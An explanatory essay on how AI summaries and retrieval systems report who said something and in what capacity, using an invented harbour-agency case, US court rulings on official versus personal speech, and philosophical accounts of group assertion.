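# Who said it, and in what capacity: how AI systems report other people's statements

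## What an AI answer has to keep track of when it reports a statement

Reported speech is speech or writing that passes on what somebody else has said, as in "She said that the limit is too high." AI systems now produce a great deal of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a court ruling, or to explain what researchers think of a new drug, mostly gets back other people's statements. A ruling contains both the court's findings and the losing side's arguments, and a summary that didn't distinguish them would mislead its reader even if every sentence matched something in the ruling.

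An accurate report has to show what was claimed, who claimed it, and whether that person was speaking for an organization or only for themselves. An AI system has to keep track of these details while it generates text, and the way it generates text explains much of how they can get lost.

### How a language model summarizes a document

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next and adding one, or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make such models. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Because the model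 learns its abilities from data, it contains no hand-written rule for keeping a speaker's name attached to a claim.

A model is also only one part of what people use. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

To summarize a document, the system puts the document's text and the user's request in the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. The model then writes something shorter. The prompt contains the speaker's name, the quotation marks and phrases such as "in my personal view", but the reader sees them only if the model repeats them. The model has to leave out most of the document, and these details are easy to omit. For example, a sentence without "in my personal view" is shorter but still grammatical and on the same subject.

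### How a retrieval system finds passages and writes from them

A model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends, so on its own it cannot answer questions about yesterday's news or a client's files. Retrieval systems address this by first fetching passages from documents or the web and then writing an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how these systems work.

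Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts its documents into passages. The simplest method uses a fixed length with some overlap. This is fast, but Tang and colleagues point out that it breaks the text off mid-thought. When a question comes in, the software looks for matching passages, either by exact words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It may then reorder the matches, cut them down to the sentences that seem useful, or summarize them. By default it pastes what is left into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes the answer.

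In older systems, the designer sets the order of these steps in advance. In newer ones, which engineers call agentic, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Information about who made a claim can be lost at several of these points. If a newspaper story names an official in its second paragraph and calls her "she" from then on, a passage cut from the seventh paragraph will contain her claim but not her name or employer. Even if the passage is intact, the pruning step may keep only sentences about the subject of the question. It may then remove the sentence explaining that she was giving a private opinion, because that sentence is about her. The model then can't tell from its prompt who made the claim or in what capacity. An agentic system could recover the missing sentence with another search, but only if it detects that something is missing. Some methods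 divide documents better by putting the boundaries where the subject changes, but they usually require an extra pass of a model over every document.

### How many people read such answers

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its yearly *Digital News Report* on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

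Among those who do, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story and 34% have the chatbot summarize the news. A third ask it how reliable a news source is, so for these users the chatbot reports on the outlets as well as their stories.

Many more people see AI summaries without using a chatbot, because search engines now show them above the results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they see these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Results are similar in other countries. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, describes the findings of the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which he co-authored and which covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan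 and the United Kingdom. He writes that 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story. In the six countries with earlier data, 38% had used generative AI to get information of some kind, up from 24% in 2025.

These readers could check who said what by opening the source. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news, so that is a little under half of the users, based on rounded, self-reported figures. The rest mostly see only the chatbot's answer.

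### The harbour agency

In an invented example, a harbour safety agency sets the speed limit for ships, and its published position is that the limit is safe and under review. The agency's deputy director says on a podcast, "Speaking for myself, the limit is too high." A newspaper reports the remark accurately, with her name, her post and the words "speaking for myself".

A user then asks an AI system about the harbour speed limit. The system retrieves the newspaper story and the agency's web page. Here are four answers it might write.

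| The AI answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| "The agency's deputy director, speaking for herself on a podcast, said that the limit is too high. The agency's official position is that the limit is safe and under review." | Correct |
| "The limit is too high." | Attribution loss |
| "The newspaper argues that the limit is too high." | Misattribution |
| "The agency says that the limit is too high." | Capacity error |

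Attribution loss turns "S says that p" into plain "p". Anyone who reads "The limit is too high" will take it for an established fact about the harbour, but the source gives one official's opinion, which conflicts with her own agency's position. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union to judging chatbots' answers about the news, has a similar category for answers that contain an opinion without clearly marking it as one. Attribution loss is somewhat wider because it also includes factual claims reported without their speaker. If the deputy director had said that collisions doubled last year, an answer that stated the doubling as fact would make the same error.

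Misattribution assigns a claim to the wrong person or organization. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists both crediting a media organization with an opinion it only reported and attributing a quotation to the wrong person. An answer would make the first mistake if it presented the deputy director's remark as the view of the newspaper that printed it, and the second if it credited the remark to the agency's director.

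A capacity error misstates the role in which someone spoke, whether for themselves, as the holder of an office, or on behalf of someone else. It presents a personal remark as an official position, or an official position as a personal remark. "The agency says that the limit is too high" is harder to catch than the other two errors because it is nearly right. The deputy director does work for the agency, she is senior, and she did say it. But the agency now appears to have reversed its position, and a shipping company might change its schedules as a result. The opposite error, "One official thinks the limit is safe," would reduce the agency's published position to one person's opinion, which a reader could reasonably ignore.

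A capacity error can fairly be called a misattribution, since it credits the agency with a claim the agency never made, and the toolkit has no separate category for it. A separate name is still useful because the error calls for a different check from ordinary misattribution. Looking up who made the remark is enough to catch "the newspaper argues". Catching "the agency says" requires knowing in what role the speaker made the remark, and also what it takes for an organization to say something, which philosophers discuss as the problem of group assertion.

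### What the report has to settle

The wrong answers each leave out or garble something that the correct one gets right. Put as questions, with the answers for the harbour case:

1. Who spoke? The deputy director.
2. For whom? Herself.
3. In whose words? Hers, as far as "the limit is too high" goes.
4. Through which outlet? A podcast, and then a newspaper.
5. Who now vouches for the claim? She does. The agency does not, and neither does the newspaper.

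The speaker is the person who produced the words. The principal is the person or organization that the words commit to a position. On the podcast, the deputy director was both. When an agency's press officer reads out a statement, the press officer is the speaker and the agency is the principal, so an answer that names only one of them may leave the reader unsure who the other is.

A direct quotation gives the speaker's exact words, normally in quotation marks. An indirect report gives what she said in the reporter's words, as in "she said that the limit is too high". The reporter may change the wording, and sometimes must, as when her "myself" becomes "herself", but may not change the meaning. An answer that reports that she called the limit "dangerous" quotes a word she never used. Removing the quotation marks would help only a little, because "dangerous" is a stronger claim than "too high".

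The outlet matters because the AI system in the example had only a newspaper's account of the podcast. If the journalist misheard, the answer will repeat the mistake. A cautious answer might therefore begin, "According to the newspaper, the deputy director said ...", which correctly identifies both the speaker and the source of the report. "The newspaper argues" is wrong because the verb attributes the deputy director's claim to the newspaper.

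Someone who asserts a claim vouches for it, which means being answerable for its truth. Philosophers call this commitment. In the harbour case, the deputy director is answerable for the claim that the limit is too high. The newspaper is answerable for the claim that she said so, and would owe its readers a correction if she had not. The agency is answerable for the claim that the limit is safe. A correct AI answer asserts only that these parties took these positions. The sentence "The limit is too high" is a claim about the limit itself, with no attribution to the deputy director. It is debatable whether a computer program can be answerable for anything, but readers will still take that sentence as a statement of fact.

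### Faithful, truthful, honest

People who criticize an AI answer for getting a source wrong may mean that it is unfaithful, untruthful or dishonest. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents it draws on, whether or not they are true. It is truthful if it contains no false statements, whatever the system believes or intends. A system is honest if it does not state what it takes to be false or try to create false beliefs.

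Tang and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from truth in describing how researchers test retrieval systems. Researchers can check whether an answer is correct and whether the evidence supports it. In the harbour case, suppose engineers later establish that ships do go too fast. "The limit is too high" would then have been true all along but still unfaithful, because neither the newspaper nor the agency had asserted it. "The agency says that the limit is too high" would still be false, because it is a claim about what the agency said.

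If the newspaper misheard the deputy director, and she actually said that the limit is *not* too high, an answer that accurately repeated the newspaper's version would still misreport what she said. Beginning the answer with "According to the newspaper" would make it true, although most readers would still get the wrong idea of her opinion.

Comparing the answer with the documents and the facts does not show whether it was honest. A system could wrongly write "The agency says that the limit is too high" because it confused two roles, or it could write the same sentence despite having the right information, and only the second case could be dishonest.

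## Speaking for oneself and speaking in an official role

The harbour agency's deputy director could say "The limit is too high" on a podcast, in a memo to her boss or at a press conference. Only the press conference would give listeners good reason to think that the agency had changed its position. The difference is her capacity, the role in which she speaks. Sociologists worked out a vocabulary for such roles, and American courts have had to develop tests for telling them apart in order to decide lawsuits.

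### Who voices the words, who writes them and who is committed

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) considers the everyday notion of a speaker too crude and divides it into three roles. The animator voices the words. The author selects the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whom the words commit. In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles, so the word "speaker" is enough. But someone reading from a script may voice opinions that he neither composed nor holds.

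Goffman also describes the principal as someone whose beliefs the words express, and Messerli's summary of him in *Participation structure in fictional discourse* (2017) includes only that part. For reporting, commitment is a better criterion than belief. A president who privately doubts a policy is still committed to it once her press secretary has announced it, and the announcement is much easier to check than her beliefs.

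When a press secretary reads out a text that a speechwriter drafted, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the president is the principal. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives a real example from 2017, when Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, repeated a prepared denial, and a PolitiFact reporter wrote that Obama had made the denial through Lewis. That wording identifies Lewis as the speaker and Obama as the person committed to the denial. It can safely leave out whoever drafted the text, because Obama would be just as committed even if the drafter disagreed with every line.

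Interpreters make authorship harder to assign because a translation needs new words. The interpreter voices them, but the original speaker remains the principal. *Variable embodiment of stance-taking and footing in simultaneous interpreting* describes the researchers Vranjes and Brône's argument that the two share authorship. Goffman points out that the original speaker may be using words that someone else wrote. An AI answer that quotes the English version of a foreign leader's remarks should mention the interpreter, who may have chosen between "worried" and "alarmed".

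Three roles are still too few for some purposes. In *Putting linguistics on a proper footing* (1988), the linguist Stephen Levinson broke them down into simpler features: whether someone takes part in the encounter, transmits the message, has the motive for conveying it, and gives it its form. A press secretary who reads out a president's statement only transmits it, but when she answers reporters' questions in her own words, she also gives the message its form, although the motive is still the president's. Her wording may go slightly further than the president intended, so a report that quotes it should name her too.

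Levinson also suggested grounding such roles in grammar and in speech activities that recur across languages. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* develops this suggestion with examples from Vietnamese and English. English has no verb ending that means "officially", so a reader has to work out a speaker's capacity from other words or from the setting.

### A definition of capacity

According to Goffman, a principal always acts in some role, such as group member or office holder. Committee members call switching roles "changing hats". If the deputy director tells a meeting, "As deputy director I enforce this limit, but as someone who sails here I think it's too high," she chooses and speaks all the words herself, and only her role changes halfway through.

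To state the capacity in which someone spoke, you need to know which role they were acting in and who their words committed to a position. There are three main possibilities for the deputy director.

- **She speaks for herself.** On the podcast, her remark commits nobody else.
- **She speaks as the holder of her office.** She writes a memo recommending a lower limit, because advising the agency's head is part of her job. The memo is official work, but the agency has not adopted its recommendation.
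- **She speaks on behalf of the agency.** At a press conference, she announces that the agency considers the limit too high. This commits the agency, provided that she has the authority to make such announcements.

The word "official" fits both the memo and the press conference, so a reader can't tell from it, or from her name, which one took place. "The deputy director said that the limit is too high" would be accurate in all three situations. Goffman uses the term "embedding" for sentences like this, where one person's words contain another's, and he warns that embedding is easy to confuse with social roles.

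### The test in Lindke v. Freed

James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, had a public Facebook page on which he described himself as a father, a husband and the city manager. He posted mostly about his personal life but also about city business. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Kevin Lindke criticized the city's response in the comments. Freed deleted the comments and eventually blocked him. Lindke sued under the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private individuals, so the case depended on whether Freed had acted in his capacity as city manager or as a private citizen.

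Lower courts disagreed about how to decide such cases, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials’ Use of Social Media* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. In a similar case about two school board members, one appeals court gave weight to the official appearance of their pages. The appeals court that ruled for Freed looked instead at whether his duties required him to have the page and whether city resources supported it.

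In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set a new test. An official's social media activity counts as the state's only if the official had actual authority to speak for the state on the matter and purported to use that authority in the posts in question.

Authority to speak in an official role can come from a statute, an ordinance, a regulation or a well-settled custom. It has to cover the particular subject, so a general permission to communicate with residents is not enough. A statement made without this authority is not official, even if it looks official.

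Officials purport to use their authority when they present themselves as using it. To decide whether an official did so, a court examines the content and function of each post. A post that invokes the official's authority to announce something unavailable elsewhere is official, while one that repeats available information is more likely to be personal. The Congressional Research Service lists further signs from the opinion that a post is official, such as an immediate legal effect or the use of government staff to write it. A label such as "this is the personal page of James R. Freed" would have created a heavy presumption that Freed's posts were personal, but his page had no such label. The Supreme Court did not decide in which capacity he had acted and sent the case back to the lower court.

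Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, illustrated the distinction with an example that appears in Education Week's *When Blocking Social Media Critics, School Officials Have Protections, Supreme Court Says* (2024). A school board president announces at a meeting that the board has lifted its pandemic restrictions, and the next evening she tells friends the same thing at a barbecue. She acts officially at the meeting and privately at the barbecue, but the board has lifted the restrictions in either case, so a friend who repeats the news is right. Someone speaking privately can still describe an official position accurately. A report of the barbecue conversation could correctly credit the board with the decision, as long as it did not present the conversation as the official announcement.

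### Applying the test to the harbour

It is unclear from the newspaper story about the podcast whether the agency's rules or settled practice allow the deputy director to announce positions on speed limits. But she said "speaking for myself", so she did not claim to be using whatever authority she has. Officials can choose the capacity in which they speak, as Barrett wrote in a passage quoted in the magazine Reason (2024). The test requires both authority and a claim to be using it, so an AI system can conclude, without seeing the agency's rules, that her remark was not the agency's.

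If the deputy director had said, "The agency has concluded that the limit is too high," she would have claimed to speak for the agency. Whether she did would be less certain, and would depend on her authority. A careful AI system would report that the deputy director said the agency had reached this conclusion, and add that the agency's published position was still that the limit is safe. If a clerk with no authority posted the same sentence under the agency's logo, the post would look official but would not commit the agency to anything.

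The test is limited as a guide for reporting. Courts use it to decide whether someone can sue an official for violating the Constitution, and it puts the burden of proof on the person suing so that officials keep their right to discuss public affairs privately. A court has to reach a decision even when the evidence is thin, but an AI system can say that the official did not make clear whether she was speaking for the agency.

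### When speaking is part of the job

Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, found what he considered serious misrepresentations in the sworn statement police had used to obtain a search warrant. He wrote a memo to his supervisors recommending that they drop the case, but they went ahead with it. Ceballos sued, alleging that they retaliated by reassigning him, transferring him and denying him a promotion.

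In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), five of the nine justices held that the First Amendment did not protect a prosecutor from his employer's discipline over a memo, because he had written it as part of his duties. They contrasted him with a teacher in an earlier case who had written to a local newspaper about school funding, as any resident might. Employees can speak as citizens inside the office and about their own work, so neither the place nor the subject alone determines whether an employee is speaking as a citizen. A written job description does not determine this either, since the majority noted that such descriptions often bear little resemblance to what employees actually do.

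*Garcetti* and *Lindke* draw the line between personal and official speech in different places. Ceballos wrote his memo as part of his job as a prosecutor, but he was not speaking for the district attorney's office, whose position was to prosecute. "A deputy district attorney recommended dropping the case" is accurate. "The district attorney's office recommended dropping the case" and "Ceballos, speaking as a private citizen, wanted the case dropped" are both capacity errors.

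Justice David Souter, one of four dissenters, objected to separating the citizen from the employee so strictly. He cited a teacher who had addressed a school board as both its employee and a concerned citizen, and argued that some people choose public service because they care about the issues they handle at work. He seems right that a person can speak in two roles at once. This is less of a problem for a report, which can mention both roles, than for a court that must decide whether the speech is protected.

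### Five hard cases

The evidence for someone's capacity can be far from the remark itself.

| Case | Cues to the capacity | Where they usually appear |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's private account | A "personal" label; whether the post announces or orders something; whether the ministry has published the same news | The profile; the post; the ministry's own website |
| A chief executive musing in an interview | "I sometimes wonder" or "we have decided"; what the interviewer asked; any company announcement | The remark; the question before it; the company's website |
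| A central bank staff paper | A notice that the views are the authors' own; the name of the series | The title page or a footnote on it |
| A judge's concurrence | The list of who wrote what; the heading "concurring"; "I" instead of "we" | The first page of the decision; the top of the separate opinion; its sentences |
| An unnamed "senior official" | The reason for anonymity; who arranged the conversation | The official's first mention in the news story |

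A transport minister's account might resemble Freed's page. She might post a holiday photograph, then "I've always thought fares were too high", and then "From Monday, fares will fall by 10%." The photograph is personal, the remark about fares probably is too, and the announcement is official if she has the power to make it and has not merely copied it from her ministry. A "personal" label in her profile supports reading the first two posts as personal, but an AI system that retrieves a single post may never see the label. Her authority is also limited, so a post about defence may commit the government no more than a backbencher's would.

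A chief executive usually has broad but limited authority to speak for the company. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, points out that even a CEO can negotiate a merger only if the company has properly authorized her to. In an interview, the harder question is normally whether she is using her authority or thinking aloud. Pronouns are an imperfect guide. Goffman observes that people speaking for a group often say "we", but a CEO who says "I have decided to close the ferry division" commits the company, while one who says "Maybe we'll all be flying to work by then" does not. If she says she can imagine a future without ferries, an AI answer should report that she can imagine it, not that the company plans to stop running them.

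Economists at a central bank often write research papers as part of their job, with a notice that they are not speaking for the bank. They are in the same position as Ceballos with his memo. "Economists at the central bank estimate, in a staff paper, that the tax raised prices" is accurate, whereas "the central bank estimates" is a capacity error. The word "we" can mislead, because it means the authors in the paper and the bank in an interest-rate announcement. Some documents put the relevant details at the end. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on *Lindke* names its author, Valerie Brannon, after the last paragraph, followed by a statement that the service works solely at the direction of Congress. The briefing has no notice that the views are Brannon's own, so it is fair to credit the analysis to the service, but not to Congress.

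A concurrence is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome and wants to add something or give different reasons. According to the first page of *Boddy v. Grech*, a US appeals court decision about a speaker at a school board meeting, Judge Griffin wrote the court's opinion, Judges Bush and Nalbandian joined it, and Bush also wrote a concurrence on pages 16 to 22. Bush therefore supports everything in the court's opinion, but the court has not adopted those seven pages. He wrote them as a judge, so it would also be wrong to call them his private views.

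Someone who sees only page 19 of *Garcetti* has to tell from the grammar whose opinion it is. The majority writes "We hold", while Souter writes "I would hold", which shows that the Court held something else. The published text of *Lindke* can mislead in another way, because it opens with a syllabus, a summary of the decision by a court official called the Reporter of Decisions. A note above the syllabus states that it is no part of the Court's opinion. A quotation from it may match Barrett's reasoning closely, but the Court did not issue those words as its opinion.

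Readers cannot check whether an unnamed official had authority to speak for the government, and the news story's explanation is often the only evidence. An official who "was not authorized to discuss the talks" lacks the authority that *Lindke* requires. An official who spoke at a briefing that the ministry arranged probably had permission, but the anonymity suggests that the ministry did not want the remark attributed to it. In both cases, "the government says" would go beyond what the newspaper reported. An AI answer should keep the newspaper's description, including the reason for anonymity, and not guess who the official was.

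### Whether a disclaimer can work

A sceptic might doubt that "speaking for myself" achieves much. The podcast presumably invited the deputy director because of her job, and listeners take her opinion seriously for the same reason. Goffman writes that even a plain utterance takes its authority from the social capacity in which the speaker is acting. If her office adds weight to everything she says about ships, listeners may conclude that the agency is wavering despite her disclaimer.

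Her job gives her experience and access to accident records, which make her opinion better evidence about the limit than a passer-by's. The majority in *Garcetti* acknowledged that the public benefits from hearing the well-informed views of government employees who speak as citizens. Her disclaimer tells listeners that the agency has not endorsed her opinion, without making that opinion any less informed. If the agency keeps the limit next month, nobody can fairly accuse it of going back on a commitment.

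The sceptic could reply that the disclaimer may be a pretence. Perhaps the agency's head asked her to float the idea on the podcast to see how shipping companies would react. In Levinson's terms, the motive would then be partly the agency's, and "speaking for myself" would mislead listeners about why she raised the subject. But the arrangement is useful because the agency remains uncommitted and can drop the idea without reversing itself, so "The agency says that the limit is too high" would still be false. A journalist who discovered the arrangement should report it.

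A disclaimer fails when the words themselves carry out official business. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court made clear that a "personal" label would not make a page personal if it served as the official channel for comments on a proposed regulation, or as the only place to watch a public meeting. If the deputy director had the power to set the limit and announced, "Speaking for myself, the limit is eight knots from Monday," captains would still have to slow down.

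Suppose an agency's deputy director gives her opinion on a podcast that a limit is too high, and says she is speaking for herself. An AI answer should include both her job title and her disclaimer. If the answer says only that "the agency's deputy director said that the limit is too high", readers may assume that the agency agrees with her. Calling her "a podcast guest, speaking for herself" avoids that problem but leaves out her job, which is why her opinion is worth reporting.

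## When an organization says something

When an organization says something, a person or a document supplies the words. Philosophers call a statement a group assertion if it counts as the organization's own, and they disagree about what makes one person's words count that way. For example, if the harbour agency's deputy director misreads her notes at a press conference and announces that the speed limit is too high, it is unclear whether the agency has said so.

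### Ludwig's account: a role that others accept

According to the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, a spokesperson has what philosophers call a status function, meaning a function that depends on people's acceptance. Her words commit an organization only if the people involved accept that they do, just as a $20 bill works only because people accept it as money.

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, describes the simplest case, in which a group chooses a spokesperson and her message by consensus. What she says counts as the group's announcement if:

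1. the group has authorized her to speak for it and has given her the message;
2. the audience knows how spokespersons work, accepts the practice, and can recognize that she is acting as one;
3. she delivers that message in her role as spokesperson.

When an organization announces something, it commits itself to acting accordingly. For example, a harbour agency that has announced that a limit is safe shouldn't plan its patrols on the assumption that the limit is dangerous.

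Large organizations rarely choose anyone by consensus. A board may appoint a director, who appoints a head of communications, who appoints a press officer. Ludwig accepts such chains of authorization, but points out that members may then not know what the organization is doing in their name. Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, puts press releases and website notices, which have no speaker, in the same category as spokespersons, so an AI system can credit an agency with a statement on its official website without finding out who wrote it.

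In his account, Ludwig assumes that groups are not agents with minds of their own. If so, saying that a group "asserts" something stretches a word that properly applies to people. He compares this to a legal fiction used in adoption. Some jurisdictions issue a new birth certificate that names the adoptive parents as the birth parents, so that the existing law about parents applies to them unchanged.

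The stretched meaning matters when a group votes. In Ludwig's example, a chess club agrees to meet at the library on Friday nights if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. It votes on each question separately:

| | One third of members | Another third | The last third | The club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the location central? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the time convenient? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
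| Are the facilities adequate? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are all three conditions met? | No | No | No | Yes |

For each criterion, two-thirds of the members vote that the library meets it, so the club announces that the library meets them all, although every member thinks it fails one. Ludwig still counts the announcement as sincere because, on his account, a group is sincere when its members have jointly committed to acting on what it announces. A journalist could truthfully write both that the club says the library is suitable and that none of its members think it is.

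### Spokespersons who choose their own words

A spokesperson who can only read out a prepared text isn't much use when reporters ask questions, so most spokespersons have some freedom in what they say. This complicates the first condition, because the group can't have authorized sentences it never saw. Ludwig's solution is to credit the organization with the gist and the spokesperson with the details.

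In 2015 Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, told a television interviewer how the government meant to defeat the Islamic State. "I think there's a few stages here," she said, adding that the current one was to take the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. Ludwig would accept a report that the Obama administration said it had a plan in several stages, beginning with that one. But it would be wrong to report that the administration said Harf *thinks* there are a few stages.

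Some spokespersons blur whether they are speaking for themselves or for their organization. When an interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether President Trump disbelieved Obama's denial of wiretapping, she questioned the other side's track record and said she wasn't buying it, but added that she could not speak for the president on whether Trump believed the accusation. Ludwig explains that viewers will take the first remark as the administration's view, and the administration can later say it never took that view. An AI summary that read "The White House rejected Obama's denial" would help the administration convey a view it could later disown. A better summary would name Sanders and include her refusal to speak for the president.

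Ludwig thinks an organization can disown what its spokesperson says if she exceeds her authority, clearly contradicts her instructions, or adds details that the organization never settled. For example, when Sean Spicer claimed at a White House briefing in 2017 that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, people did not take the administration to be committed to that claim. But if the organization knows what its spokesperson said and has had a chance to disown it, Ludwig suggests that in many contexts its silence counts as endorsement. He admits that the limits of a spokesperson's authority are vague, and that this suits organizations because they can edit the record afterwards.

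Some people have the authority to make policy as well as describe it. When President Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces, his order counted as the United States desegregating them. Likewise, if the harbour agency's director has the power to set the limit, her announcement of a new one commits the agency even if it surprises everyone else there. If a press officer without that power announces a limit that surprises everyone at the agency, the announcement is probably a mistake.

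### Lackey's account: the organization itself asserts

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, distinguishes two ways in which a group can assert something. In a coordinated assertion, everyone takes part, as when stranded tourists work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. It has two conditions:

1. the members coordinate their individual acts;
2. all of them reasonably intend to convey the claim together through those acts.

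Groups more often speak through someone with authority. In an authority-based assertion, a spokesperson:

1. reasonably intends to convey the claim through the content of what she says, writes or signals;
2. has the authority to convey information on that subject for the group;
3. acts in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

The second condition limits the subjects on which a spokesperson can speak for an organization. A tobacco company's spokesperson on the safety of smoking doesn't speak for the company when he names a favourite film. The third condition is that he must be speaking in his role as spokesperson. If he tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored valid evidence, he is speaking as a husband, so the company hasn't asserted it.

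Neither list covers what the members know or believe. In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells her that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and she says it does not. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has now asserted this.

Lackey argues by elimination that the company itself made the assertion. Somebody made it, and no member of the company did. She argues that the spokesperson didn't either, because the usual rules for assertion don't apply to a spokesperson. Someone who asserts a claim should have good grounds for it, expresses a belief if she is sincere, and has to answer anyone who challenges it. A spokesperson's job is to say what best reflects the group's view, whatever she thinks of it, and to refer challenges back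 to the group.

We can blame a spokesperson who knowingly passes on a falsehood for helping to spread it without treating it as her own claim. Ludwig also denies that she is speaking in her own voice. He and Lackey disagree about the last step, because he thinks only the members and their representatives ever do anything. A writer deciding whether to use "the company says" doesn't need to settle that dispute, since the phrase is acceptable on both accounts in ordinary cases.

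Lackey imagines three committee members who each submit a claim to an automated system, which combines them and publishes a fourth claim as the committee's view. Nobody intended to convey the fourth claim, so under her first condition the committee has not asserted it. An AI system does something similar when it combines three of an agency's documents and writes "The agency's position is ..." Unless one of the documents states that position, the system should present it as an inference.

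### Who has to accept the spokesperson

Lackey objects to Ludwig's requirement that the audience accept a spokesperson. Suppose a police chief has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and appoints a woman, Jane, in a town so sexist that the residents refuse to listen to her. On Lackey's view, Jane still speaks for the department. Otherwise a prejudiced audience could prevent women from ever being spokespersons, and Jane's statement might become the department's own years later, once attitudes had improved.

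Jane's colleagues may reject her too. Ludwig argued that people accept an organization's arrangements by joining it, and in *Proxy Agency* he compares this to accepting a contract without reading the fine print. Lackey answers with the example of a recruit who joins the department solely to undermine its sexist rules. He is paid and has the same powers as any other officer. She argues that if even he "accepts" the rules, the word has lost its meaning.

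Ludwig replies that Lackey is looking at too small a group. The chief's power to appoint Jane depends on a legal system that a much larger population accepts, and laws are still laws even if some people ignore them. This seems a good answer about Jane, but it helps less with groups that don't depend on a legal system.

Lackey describes protesters outside a dean's office. On the first day one of them, Mary, tells the media that the group objects to the firing of a professor. At that point she is only giving her own view of what the others think. If the protesters go on meeting and nobody objects to her reporting their views, she eventually acquires the authority to speak for them. A defender of Ludwig could call this tacit acceptance. But Lackey thinks a speaker can acquire authority this way even if the others kept quiet because he bullied them, and it would be strange to call that acceptance.

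For Lackey, authority can come from agreement, tradition, a lack of objections or even force, and it doesn't have to be legitimate. So if rebels seize a government and their spokesman announces its position, a newspaper can report the announcement as the government's without approving of the coup. Sometimes two people have a claim to the same authority. In one of Lackey's examples, everyone treats the king as the nation's spokesperson, and nobody has noticed that the law gives that role to the queen. If they contradict each other, Lackey says they have to settle who has the final authority, and until they do, a report should attribute each statement to the person who made it.

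### Paterson's account: who has to answer for the statement

Many philosophers assume that the speaker is whoever intends to communicate something. Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, argues against this with the example of a union's negotiator who is authorized to accept or refuse offers. The members don't know which offer she is accepting, or when, so the intention to accept it is hers. Yet the deal binds the union. Paterson concludes that the speaker is whoever bears responsibility for the statement, much as the head of a department is responsible for her subordinates' work. For an assertion, bearing responsibility means roughly being answerable for its truth.

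Paterson distinguishes two degrees of being a speaker. A group is a minor speaker if:

1. someone makes a statement on its behalf;
2. the statement gives the group the responsibilities that go with it.

It is a major speaker if, in addition:

3. the group has chosen to take on those responsibilities, by authorizing the person beforehand or by adopting the statement afterwards.

Paterson uses this distinction to reconsider another of Lackey's examples, an unpopular king who has the legal authority to speak for his nation although none of his subjects acknowledge it. Lackey says the king still speaks for the nation as long as he has that authority. Paterson replies that if nobody at all recognizes it, the king can't speak for the nation in either sense. If his declaration of war does bind the country, the nation is a minor speaker, and its citizens can consistently try to reverse a declaration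 they never chose. "The country declared war" would be true, but it wouldn't imply that the country's people had any part in declaring it.

An organization can adopt a statement after someone else has made it, much as you can accept or object to a dinner order a friend placed for you while you were away from the table. Suppose the harbour agency announces, a week after the podcast, that its deputy director was right about the speed limit. Her remark was personal when she made it, but the agency now shares responsibility for the claim. An AI system that retrieved only the original newspaper story would miss this change.

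### The same cases under each account

Suppose the harbour agency has told its press officer to say that the limit is safe and under review. The verdicts below come from applying the conditions above, and the philosophers themselves reached only some of them.

| Case | Ludwig | Lackey | Paterson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press officer says that the limit will fall next month | The agency may disown it | The agency's statement if she blundered; her own if she was pursuing her own aims | The agency's, if it is within the bounds of what the agency authorized |
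| In a leaked memo, the director tells staff that the limit is too high | A statement to staff | A statement to staff | The agency answers to its staff for it |
| A safety committee decides by six votes to three that the limit is safe | The committee's statement | The committee's statement | The committee's statement |
| A board member with no authority to speak tells a reporter, "We think it's too high" | Her own statement | Her own statement | Her own, unless the agency adopts it |
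| The agency says nothing | No statement, but silence may endorse what its spokesperson said | No statement, but silence may give someone authority in future | No statement, unless the silence amounts to accepting responsibility |

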